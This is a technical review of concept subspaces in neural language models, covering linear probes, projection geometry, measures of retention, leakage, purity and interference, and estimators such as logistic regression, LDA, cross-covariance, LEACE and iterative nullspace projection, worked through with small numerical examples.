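# Concept subspaces in neural language models: uniqueness, containment, disentanglement and the choice of estimator

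## Hidden states, linear probes and concept subspaces

A concept subspace is a linear subspace of a neural network's internal vector space in which researchers propose that the network represents a human-interpretable concept, such as gender or part of speech. Much of the work on interpreting and controlling text and speech models relies on concept subspaces, which researchers use to find out what a network has learned from its training data or to delete a concept they do not want it to use. Different research communities have developed different procedures for finding these subspaces but have done little to compare them systematically. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five procedures on a text model (BERT) and a speech model (HuBERT), and found that conclusions about a concept depend on the procedure used.

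### Hidden states and concepts

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word, text or short frame of audio. HuBERT's hidden states have 768 numbers per frame, so each one is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the full space here and the "ambient space" in many papers. Older word embeddings such as word2vec give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a hidden state in BERT depends on the surrounding text.

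Naowarat and colleagues define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In practice, a concept is a label that someone can attach to each example, whether or not the network uses it. Their text data are short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders, and BERT turns each biography into a single vector.

### Linear probes

Researchers test whether hidden states carry information about a concept by training a second, much smaller classifier on them, called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the setup. The original model f turns an input x into a hidden state f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that hidden state to a predicted label. The experimenter trains g on labelled examples without changing f, then reports g's accuracy.

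A linear probe gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the hidden state's position along a single weight vector w. Moving the hidden state at right angles to w doesn't change the prediction, so a two-class linear probe for gender uses only one direction out of the hundreds available. The directions that a classifier uses in this way are called its readout directions.

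A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. In the experiments of Naowarat and colleagues, predicting the more common gender for every biography would be right 53.5% of the time, while a linear probe on BERT's full space reaches 99.1%. For profession, the figures are 30.0% and 74.7%. The profession probe makes many more mistakes, but both probes beat their baselines by about 45 percentage points.

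One stricter comparison is to train the probe on the hidden states of a randomized network. Such probes do surprisingly well, so part of any probe's success may not come from what the network learned. For another comparison, Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work Belinkov reviews, trained probes on randomized labels that could only be memorized, and subtracted the accuracy on those from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' accuracy came from memorizing. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. Whichever probe one picks, its success shows that the hidden states correlate with the labels, but not that the original model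 uses the concept to make its own predictions.

### Subspaces, complements and projections

The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by multiplying each one by a number and adding the results. A span is a linear subspace. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the origin, the lines and planes through it, and the whole space. Formally, Naowarat and colleagues count any subspace of the full space as a concept subspace, and they propose four measures for judging which ones are better.

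The usual tool for working with a subspace is a projection, a matrix P with P² = P, so applying it a second time changes nothing. Its image is the subspace it maps onto, and its kernel is the subspace it sends to zero. Any hidden state h is the sum of Ph, which lies in the image, and h − Ph, which lies in the kernel. If the image is the concept subspace, the kernel is a complementary subspace, and researchers can keep Ph to study the concept by itself or h − Ph to erase it. Papers differ on whether P keeps the concept or erases it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel et al., 2022) uses P for the matrix that erases the concept, so the concept subspace there is the kernel of P.

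A projection is orthogonal if its kernel is at right angles to its image, and oblique otherwise. The difference is easiest to see on one point in the plane. Take (4, 2) and three projections:

| Type | Image | Kernel | (4, 2) goes to | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | horizontal axis | vertical axis | (4, 0) | 2.00 |
| Oblique | horizontal axis | line through (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.83 |
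| Orthogonal | line through (1, −1) | line through (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4.24 |

The first projection drops the point straight down. The second, whose matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), has the same image but slides the point along the diagonal until it reaches the axis. It splits (4, 2) into (2, 0) + (2, 2) and removes (2, 2). A subspace therefore does not determine its complement. The horizontal axis has the vertical axis as its complement under the first projection and the diagonal under the second, so "what is left after removing the subspace" depends on the projection.

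An orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of the image, which is why earlier erasure methods used them. In the first two rows, the orthogonal projection moves the point by 2.00 and the oblique one by 2.83. If the diagonal must be erased, however, the kernel is fixed and the image can be chosen, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows. Here the oblique projection moves the point less. For the point (1, −1), the third projection does better because it leaves that point where it is, so the best image depends on where the data lie. Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) bases an erasure method on this freedom to choose the image, and its projections are generally oblique.

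### Covariance and class means

Several procedures for choosing the directions in a concept subspace start from covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. The concept's label can be written as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. The cross-covariance matrix then has one row for each coordinate of the hidden state and one column for each class, and each entry is the covariance between that coordinate and the label's 0-or-1 value for that class.

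These entries have a plain meaning, which *LEACE* derives in one line. Let Xᵢ be the i-th coordinate of the hidden state and let Zⱼ be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. The average of XᵢZⱼ is the share of class j in the data times the average of Xᵢ within class j, because all other examples contribute zero. The average of Zⱼ is just the share of class j. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages gives

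Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = Pr(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

The term in brackets is the class-mean offset, the difference between the mean for class j and the overall mean. Column j of the matrix is therefore this offset scaled by the frequency of class j.

For example, suppose 40% of the points belong to class A, with mean (5, 3), and 60% to class B, with mean (0, −2). The overall mean is (2, 0), so the offsets are (3, 3) for A and (−2, −2) for B. Multiplying each offset by its class's share of the points gives the two columns of the cross-covariance matrix, (1.2, 1.2) and (−1.2, −1.2). The columns always sum to zero, so k classes give at most k − 1 independent directions. A binary gender label therefore gives at most one, and 28 professions give at most 27.

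Both columns lie along the diagonal. The first projection in the table maps the two class means to (5, 0) and (0, 0), which are still well apart. The second maps both means to (2, 0), and the third maps both to (1, −1). Whether the means coincide after projection depends only on the kernel.

### From word analogies to the linear subspace hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions became popular through word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on word2vec vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) showed that this test does not separate how consistent the offset between paired words is from which words are already neighbours in the space. *Analogies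 minus analogy test* (2020) agreed that the standard test is flawed but still found regularities in several popular embeddings.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, extended the single offset to a subspace. Using 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News text, they computed the differences between the words in ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". These differences are not parallel, because words have other senses ("man the station"), each pair has its own associations, and finite text adds noise. They therefore ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the ten differences. One component explained far more of the variance than any other, and explained variance fell much more steeply after it than it did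 for ten random vectors. They took this component as the gender direction, while allowing that a gender subspace could have more dimensions.

For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then subtracted the part of its vector that lies in the gender subspace and rescaled the rest to unit length. Apart from the rescaling, this projects the vector orthogonally onto the subspace's complement, and it is an early case of what researchers now call concept erasure.

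Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, pointed out that this procedure assumes gender bias forms a linear subspace. They called this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis and tested it by building non-linear versions of the method, which did about as well as the linear one on association tests, stereotypes of professions and word similarity. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings. The results are decent evidence that non-linear methods gain little, but weaker evidence that the linear subspace contains all the bias, because, as they note, other researchers had already found that some gender bias remained in embeddings after the subspace was removed.

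Later papers state the hypothesis more strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote of a direction that "largely captures gender". *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* describes a subspace that fully contains the bias information, and extends the same notion to any concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) state the hypothesis for the hidden states of language models, where one linear subspace is supposed to contain all the information about a concept such as verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural). Some networks are known to store some information in non-linear form, but most of this research still takes the linear hypothesis as its working assumption.

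### Reading a concept and removing it

Two lines of work with different aims build on this assumption. The first, probing, tests whether a concept can be predicted from the hidden states. Belinkov traces it to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Researchers wanted to know what opaque models had learned about language without being explicitly taught. A subspace is good for this purpose if a classifier restricted to it performs well.

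Concept erasure means trying to remove a concept while damaging as little else as possible. *LEACE* gives two reasons to do this. One is fairness, for instance to keep a classifier that assigns professions from using gender. The other is interpretability, since researchers can delete a concept, run the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

Probing and erasure place different demands on a subspace, so they may not find the same one. Probing needs only one direction that predicts the concept, whereas erasure stops linear classifiers only if no such direction remains. A probing procedure can therefore stop at the best direction it finds and miss others, and high probe accuracy doesn't rule this out. An erasure procedure has to deal with all of them, and it may also remove a good deal of unrelated information.

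The linear subspace hypothesis does not help to choose between the results, because every version of it is only a claim that a suitable subspace exists. The full space trivially satisfies it, as does any subspace that contains a suitable one. Even requiring the subspace to be small does not single one out. In the example with classes A and B, the first coordinate averages 5 for A and 0 for B, and the second averages 3 for A and −2 for B. If the points lie close to their class means, a probe can tell the classes apart using either coordinate alone. The horizontal and vertical axes are then two orthogonal one-dimensional subspaces, each sufficient to read the concept. What researchers call "the" subspace of a concept in BERT or HuBERT may therefore not be the only one.

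## Four measures of how a subspace holds a concept

Naowarat and colleagues score a candidate subspace by training four probes. Two predict the concept the subspace is supposed to represent, one from the part of the hidden state inside the subspace and one from the rest. The other two do the same for a second concept, such as profession when the subspace is meant for gender.

| Measure | What the probe reports | Best case | Worst case |
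|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy for the concept inside its subspace | full-space accuracy | majority baseline |
| Leakage | accuracy for the concept after removal | majority baseline | full-space accuracy |
| Purity | error for the second concept inside the subspace | error of the majority guess | full-space error |
| Interference | error for the second concept after removal | full-space error | error of the majority guess |

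A subspace contains a concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It is disentangled from the second concept if purity is high and interference is low. Purity is an error rate that should be high, because a probe predicts profession badly from a good gender subspace.

The upper bound holds because a linear probe on a projected hidden state is also a linear probe on the original one, with different weights, so projection can't give a linear probe anything new to use. The lower bound holds because a probe can always ignore its input and guess the most common class. Trained probes sometimes exceed the upper bound slightly, because a probe with fewer dimensions overfits less.

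Erasure papers usually report leakage (which they call guardedness) and interference (which they call collateral damage), but not retention or purity. Probing papers focus on retention.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives every verb a hidden state with three coordinates. The concept is grammatical number, and 60% of the verbs are singular. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the verb's number 90% of the time, for singular and plural verbs alike. The second coordinate copies the first exactly. The third works the same way as the first, but for tense. Tense is unrelated to number, and 60% of the verbs are in the present tense. A linear probe on the full space predicts either concept with 90% accuracy.

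Here are the scores, in percent, of three candidate subspaces for number, all with orthogonal projections:

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 90 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Diagonal, the line through (1, 1, 0) | 90 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Plane spanned by the diagonal and the third axis | 90 | 60 | 10 | 40 |

Retention is perfect in every row. Removing the first axis still leaves number fully recoverable from the copy in the second coordinate. Removing the diagonal removes both copies, because the first two coordinates are always equal. The plane contains number just as well as the diagonal does, but it also contains tense, so its purity and interference are the worst possible.

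Leakage is the retention of the complement. The complement of the first axis is the plane of the second and third coordinates, which would also have 90% retention if it were proposed as the number subspace. High retention in one subspace does not limit retention in its complement, so it cannot prove containment by itself.

Low leakage doesn't prove containment either. For example, a model might have two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is the same 90% reliable signal for number and n is 1 or −1 at random. A probe on the full space can recover s by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. The orthogonal projection onto the horizontal axis keeps only s + n, which is zero half of the time. In those cases the probe can only make the 60% guess, so retention is 75%. Leakage is 60%, because the vertical axis holds only noise. An oblique projection that slides points along the diagonal to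 the horizontal axis sends (s + n, n) to (s, 0) instead. This raises retention to 90%, although the image and leakage are the same. The scores therefore depend on which projection is used, even when the image is fixed.

### Why disentanglement depends on direction and size

Disentanglement is not symmetric. In the three-coordinate model, an estimator might return the diagonal as the subspace for number and the plane as the subspace for tense. A probe can't read tense from the diagonal, and removing the diagonal leaves tense intact. But a probe can read number from the plane, and removing the plane also removes number. Someone who tested only the number subspace would miss the overlap.

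The size of a subspace also affects how disentangled it looks. A two-class concept usually gets a single direction, which is unlikely to separate 28 professions or to coincide with the directions that encode them, so it easily scores well. A profession subspace has many more dimensions and therefore much more room for information about other concepts. Naowarat and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where the gender subspace looks disentangled from profession but the profession subspace holds some gender information.

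The full space is a concept subspace with perfect scores for retention and leakage and the worst possible scores for purity and interference. An estimator can therefore improve containment by adding dimensions, so comparisons between subspaces of very different sizes need care. A random subspace spanned by as many vectors as the concept has classes is a useful reference, and Naowarat and colleagues score one alongside their estimators.

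### Why the data need three parts

The scores also depend on which examples are used at each step. Naowarat and colleagues split their data into three disjoint parts: one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probe and one to test it. This separates how well the subspace generalizes from how well the probe does.

Earlier erasure studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probe on the same examples. For LEACE, this hides any failure to generalize. Its projection makes the class means exactly equal on the examples used to fit it, so a linear probe trained on those examples learns to ignore the hidden state and make a constant prediction. The probe then scores at the majority baseline on any test set, even a fresh one in which the classes still differ. A probe trained on new examples, whose class means still differ slightly after the projection, can detect the remaining information.

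The effect can be large. For speaker identity in HuBERT, leakage after LEACE is 2.7%, its floor, when the same examples serve both purposes, and 54.4% when each purpose has its own examples. The separate examples also came from different speakers, so the gap reflects both new samples and new classes.

### Where the scores lose their meaning

The framework compares two concepts at a time, so a number subspace that is disentangled from tense could still hold information about grammatical person, which would only be found by a separate test. Naowarat and colleagues suggest combining the scores over many second concepts but have not done so.

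They also warn against comparing scores across models, because the best and worst cases depend on each model's full-space accuracy. Comparing scores across tasks is no safer, because two classes are easier to predict than forty, and adjusting for the majority baseline only partly corrects for this.

When full-space accuracy is low, the best and worst possible scores are close together. If the full space gave 62% for number instead of 90%, no subspace could have leakage above 62%, and removing a random direction would look like a successful erasure. Weak representations therefore tend to produce good scores for leakage, purity and interference. If two concepts are inherently linked, as a city's country is to its continent, no subspace can separate them fully, so a poor disentanglement score does not necessarily mean the estimator is poor.

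### Guardedness and usable information

Linear guardedness is similar to minimal leakage, but it is a condition on expected loss, whereas leakage is a measured accuracy. It requires that no linear predictor achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probes, is convex but accuracy is not, and a linear predictor can beat a constant guess on either measure without beating it on the other.

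Suppose 90% of verbs were singular. A probe might lower its loss by using the hidden state to vary its estimated probability of "singular" between 80% and 95%, but it would still predict "singular" for every verb. Leakage would then be at the baseline even though guardedness fails.

The opposite case can occur with two equally common classes on a line. Class A lies at −1 with probability 90% and at 9 with probability 10%, while class B lies at 1 with probability 90% and at −9 with probability 10%. Both classes have mean 0, and equal means are enough for linear guardedness. But a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the points correctly. Training a probe with cross-entropy would not produce that threshold, so measured leakage would be 50%.

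Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, extends the idea to any family of predictors. It measures how much lower the family's best expected log loss is with the hidden state as input than without it. The same hidden states can hold no usable information for linear predictors but plenty for a neural network.

### Criteria without a probe

Guerner and colleagues call usable information extrinsic, because it depends on a classifier that is not part of the language model. Their own criteria use the model's next-word probabilities. Let C be the concept value of the next word, X the word itself and H the hidden state. An orthogonal projection splits H into K, the part in the concept subspace, and R, the rest. I(C; H) is the mutual information between C and H, meaning how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about C. Each criterion has a ratio form in which 1 is ideal:

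| Their term | Ratio | Closest measure of Naowarat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I*(C; R) / I(C; H) | low leakage |
| Encapsulation | I*(C; K) / I(C; H) | retention |
| Containment | 1 − I*(X; K given C) / I(X; H given C) | purity |
| Stability | I*(X; R given C) / I(X; H given C) | low interference |

The two papers use "containment" differently. Guerner and colleagues mean that the subspace holds little besides the concept, which is close to purity, whereas Naowarat and colleagues mean high retention with low leakage.

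The asterisk marks a correction for correlated features. In an invented language where "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, knowing the verb reveals its number. Even if a projection removes exactly the right direction for number, the rest of the hidden state still carries 0.88 bits of information about it, and removing that information would also erase the verb. Guerner and colleagues therefore compute the starred terms as if K and R were independent. They combine the concept part from one context with the remainder from another, including combinations that no real text produces, and obtain the word probabilities from the model. They accept that independence probably never holds in practice, and assume it only so that the correct subspace gets the best score.

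They applied the criteria to subspaces that LEACE found in GPT-2 and Llama 2, for verbal number, French grammatical gender and several kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. Erasure averaged 0.64, encapsulation 0.50 and containment 0.77. For English verbal number in the large GPT-2 model, encapsulation was 0.52 and stability 1.00, so a single direction held about half the information about number, and removing it left the model's other information about the next word intact. They could not tell whether the shortfalls came from correlated features or from a non-linear encoding.

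Unlike the probe-based measures, containment and stability cover all the other information the hidden state carries about the next word, without needing labels for a second concept. However, they require a model that predicts next words, which neither BERT nor HuBERT does.

### Scores based on the model's output

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) judge a subspace by how changing it affects the model's answers. They give Llama 2 the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the hidden state inside the candidate subspace with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". If the subspace encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

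The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute to the other city's value. The Iso score is the share that leave a different attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. If 80% of replacements change the continent and the Iso score is 60%, the Disentangle score is 70%. A Disentangle score of 50% is little evidence of disentanglement, because a subspace with no effect gets 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, and replacing the entire hidden state gives roughly the reverse.

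If a probe reads the continent from a direction that the model never uses, retention is high and Cause is low. Iso also covers many attributes at once, whereas Naowarat and colleagues test one pair. But the method needs a model that generates answers, so they did not use it for BERT and HuBERT.

### Containment depends on the probe

Naowarat and colleagues used only linear probes, although their definitions allow others, and a different probe can give a different result. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, used LEACE to erase gender from the hidden states of 13 language models reading short biographies, then trained a two-layer neural network to predict it. The network was right 74.3% of the time on average, against a majority baseline of 53.9%, and reached 88.9% on Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted LEACE and trained the network on the same examples, which would normally keep the network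 from learning any linear information left in new data, so it must have relied on non-linear structure.

The reason is that LEACE equalizes the class means but not the spread of each class around its mean. If one gender lies at −1 and 1 along some direction and the other at −3 and 3, both have a mean of zero, but a non-linear probe can tell them apart by their distance from zero. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the spreads differed most, the network's average accuracy fell to 68.7%, still well above the baseline.

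Their result on Gemma-3-12B looks like an exception, because the network scored at the baseline after LEACE alone. But it reached 60.6% after they removed the two further directions. Removing directions can't add information, so the first network must have missed information that was there. A non-linear probe that scores at the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

Even linear probes can recover a concept that seems erased if researchers fit them within groups. In one profession, women's hidden states might average 1 and men's −1 along some direction, with the signs reversed in another profession. With equal numbers in each group, the overall means coincide, but a separate probe for each profession would still find gender. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained concept probes within each class of the main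 task and found that low overall leakage does not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

A stricter standard of erasure calls for a different subspace, often a larger one. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of hidden states, not just the mean, the same for every class. The number of classes determines how many dimensions a linear method like LEACE has to remove, but in their method the user chooses how many. No single choice is best, because removing more dimensions erases the concept more thoroughly but preserves less of the other information.

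The strictest standard is statistical independence between the hidden state and the concept, which would mean that no probe could recover the concept. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that an erasure method that meets two ideal conditions achieves this independence while keeping as much other information as possible. They do not prove that training on a finite sample meets those conditions, so they still have to train probes to measure how much of the concept remains.

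## How each estimator finds its subspace

Every estimator takes a set of hidden states, each with a concept label, and returns a subspace. Most of them first compute a matrix whose columns span the subspace. The singular value decomposition then gives a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. The orthogonal projection onto the subspace is UUᵀ, which depends only on the span of the original columns and not on their lengths. LEACE instead computes its projection directly.

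All the estimators here need labels. Naowarat and colleagues left out unsupervised methods such as principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, which may find interpretable subspaces but don't let researchers specify in advance which concept's subspace to find.

### A constructed example

The coordinates (s + n, n) from the previous section are enough to tell the estimators apart. In this constructed example, s is the concept and equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is noise from a standard normal distribution, independent of s. The hidden state has two coordinates:

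x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same construction, with s as a brain signal and n as a disturbance such as a heartbeat. Two sensors pick up n, and only one of them also picks up s.

The mean of the class s = 1 is (1, 0), the mean of the other class is (−1, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0), so the class-mean offsets lie along (1, 0). Within each class the points spread along a diagonal line, because n moves both coordinates together. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

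A probe can recover s without error by computing x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise, so the readout direction is (1, −1). With x₁ alone, the best probe predicts s from the sign of s + n. This is right unless the noise has the opposite sign to s and a magnitude above 1, so the accuracy is 84.1%. With x₂ alone, the accuracy is 50%.

### Logistic regression

Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) is a linear probe that turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the concept subspace is the span of the classes' weight vectors. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would not change any prediction, so only the differences between the weight vectors carry information about the concept.

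In the example, logistic regression finds (1, −1). With any other direction, the score still depends on n, and because n has no upper limit, some points would fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

This holds only if training puts no penalty on large weights, and experimenters often add one to prevent overfitting. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the effect for linear regression, where the algebra is exact. They describe the hidden states by their principal directions, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight along each principal direction is

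w = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/N),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and N is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone, so a direction in which the hidden states barely vary can get a very large weight. The principal directions of the example have variances of 2.62 and 0.38. The covariance with s is larger along the high-variance direction (0.85 against 0.53), but the weight is more than four times as large along the low-variance one (1.38 against 0.32).

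A penalty weakens this effect. In the example, the readout turns from (1, −1) without a penalty to (2, −1) when λ/N is 1, and it approaches (1, 0) as the penalty grows. In that limit, the regression returns the offset instead of the readout direction. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but a very strong penalty has the same effect on it. Two studies that both use logistic regression to find a subspace may therefore report quite different directions if their penalties differ.

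Emneby and colleagues also show how unpenalized regression can pick up noise. In a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target still has a small accidental covariance with it. The typical size of this covariance is proportional to the standard deviation σ along the direction. Regression divides the covariance by the variance σ², which leaves a weight proportional to 1/σ, so the weight grows without limit as the variance shrinks. Adding examples reduces the weight, but only in proportion to the square root of their number.

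### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes that the hidden states in each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance matrix. It computes the within-class covariance, which describes how points spread around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance, which describes how the class means spread around the overall mean. It then finds the directions with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. These are the eigenvectors, with nonzero eigenvalues, of the product of the inverse within-class covariance and the between-class covariance. They span the same subspace as the class means' offsets from the overall mean, multiplied by the inverse within-class covariance. With k classes, there are at most k − 1 such directions.

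In the example, the points in each class lie on a line, so the within-class covariance matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), has no inverse. LDA can use the total covariance Σ instead, because the two matrices give the same subspace when both have inverses. The inverse of Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying it by the offset (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the direction that logistic regression finds.

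Projecting onto this line keeps x₁ − x₂ = s, so retention is 100%. Removing the line orthogonally leaves only the position along (1, 1), which is proportional to x₁ + x₂ = s + 2n. This sum has the same sign as s unless n has the opposite sign and a magnitude of at least 1/2, so leakage is 69.1%.

If LDA's assumptions hold, LDA and unpenalized logistic regression converge to the same directions as the sample grows. Otherwise they can differ, because LDA uses only means and covariances, while logistic regression depends most on the points that are hard to classify.

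### Class means and cross-covariance

Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA), which Liu and colleagues used in 2023 to study speech models, computes the mean hidden state of each class and takes the span of these means. It ignores the spread within classes.

The cross-covariance estimator (COV) instead takes the span of the cross-covariance matrix's columns, which are the scaled class-mean offsets. In the example, these columns are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so the subspace is the horizontal axis. CPCA finds the same axis because the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), lie on it.

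The two estimators can differ by one dimension. Every offset is a combination of class means, so the CPCA subspace always contains the COV subspace. But if the hidden states are not centred, it can also contain the direction of the overall mean. Adding 5 to the second coordinate of every point would move the class means to (1, 5) and (−1, 5). CPCA would then return the whole plane, while COV would still return the horizontal axis.

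Shao and colleagues introduced cross-covariance for concept erasure in 2023 under the name spectral attribute removal, or SAL. SAL keeps only the n strongest directions of the cross-covariance matrix, where the user chooses n. The scaling of the columns therefore matters, because a rare class contributes a short column and its offset may be left out. Naowarat and colleagues keep every direction, so the scaling has no effect on their COV subspace.

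For a concept with two classes, the method reduces to subtracting one class mean from the other and removing the direction of the difference. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They also propose a variant that uses a kind of multidimensional median, which is less sensitive to outliers but takes longer to compute.

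Projecting the example onto COV's horizontal axis keeps x₁ = s + n, so COV reads the concept with errors (84.1% retention). Removing that axis leaves x₂ = n, so COV removes the concept perfectly (50% leakage, the lowest possible). LDA reads the concept perfectly but fails to remove it.

### Readout directions and class-mean offsets

Neuroscientists encountered the same split when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. They often took a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the sensor picks up the signal of interest. This inference would be wrong in the example, where the optimal classifier puts equally large weights on both coordinates even though x₂ contains no signal. The classifier uses x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁.

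An uninformative sensor can even get the larger weight. In another example constructed by Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first sensor's mean differs between the classes. The noise in the two sensors has a strong negative correlation. LDA's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the sensor without signal gets twice the weight of the other. Including it improves the classifier, since the LDA combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

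Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how the signal produces the data, x = a·s + noise, where the vector a shows how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. A backward model estimates the signal from the data as the weighted sum wᵀx. For a concept with two classes, the vector a points along the class-mean offset and w is a readout direction. In their examples, a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the vector a to locate the signal, while an engineer helping a paralysed patient control a computer needs w to estimate the signal as accurately as possible.

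For a single signal, multiplying the readout by the data's covariance matrix and dividing by the variance of the signal gives the pattern a. In the example, Σ times (1, −1) is (1, 0), and s has a variance of 1, so the result is the offset. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion to interpret decoders trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity. The readout and the pattern point in the same direction if the hidden states vary equally in all directions, or if the offset lies along a principal direction.

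The conversion works only if the readout is optimal. With the penalty that turned the readout to (2, −1), multiplying by Σ gives (3, 1), which wrongly places some of the signal in x₂. Computing the class means directly from labelled hidden states avoids this problem.

### The condition for linear guardedness

The example suggests that erasure depends on the offset, not the readout. Belrose and colleagues prove this in general in *LEACE* by showing that hidden states satisfy linear guardedness exactly when every class has the same mean.

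One half of the proof assumes that all the class means are equal. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over many outputs is at least the loss at the average output. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least what it would be if every hidden state were at its class mean. Because the class means are equal, the predictor would then always give the same output, so guessing that constant does at least as well as the predictor.

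The other half assumes that no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess, and shows that the class means must be equal. The best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency pⱼ. Now let the predictor use the hidden state, starting with all weights at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights of class j is

pⱼ · (overall mean − mean of class j).

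If any slope were nonzero, a small step downhill would lower the loss below that of the constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. So every class mean equals the overall mean.

The columns of the cross-covariance matrix are scaled class-mean offsets, so the matrix is zero exactly when the class means are equal. Every linear predictor then has the same average output in every class, which fairness researchers call statistical parity.

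These equivalences give a simple test for erasure methods that replace the hidden state h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. The constant has no effect on covariance, so the new cross-covariance is P times the old one. The method achieves linear guardedness if and only if this product is zero, which happens exactly when the kernel of P contains every class-mean offset.

COV and mean projection pass this test, and so does SAL when it keeps every direction. *LEACE* points out that the earlier papers had not proved this about their own methods. LDA fails in the example because removing (1, −1) orthogonally sends the offset (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) instead of zero.

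### Iterative nullspace projection

Before this result, researchers often tried to remove a concept by defeating one classifier after another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project the hidden states orthogonally onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors at right angles to its weights.
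3. Train a new classifier on the projected hidden states, and project onto its nullspace as well.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority class.

Each new classifier trains on data with the earlier directions removed, so its weights are orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Together, the rounds amount to a single orthogonal projection whose kernel is the span of all the weight vectors. For a two-class concept, each round removes one dimension.

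In the example, the first classifier uses the direction (1, −1), and removing it leaves s + 2n along the diagonal. A second classifier still predicts s from that remainder with 69.1% accuracy, so INLP removes the diagonal too. Removing both directions erases the whole two-dimensional hidden state, although removing the horizontal axis would have been enough to erase the concept.

The kernel condition explains why INLP is wasteful. INLP achieves guardedness only when the span of its weight vectors contains the offsets, but its classifiers return readout directions. If the noise is correlated across coordinates, each readout direction captures only part of the offset, so INLP needs more rounds to capture the rest. An eraser can disable one existing classifier if its image lies inside that classifier's nullspace, but to disable every classifier trained afterwards, its kernel must contain the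 offsets.

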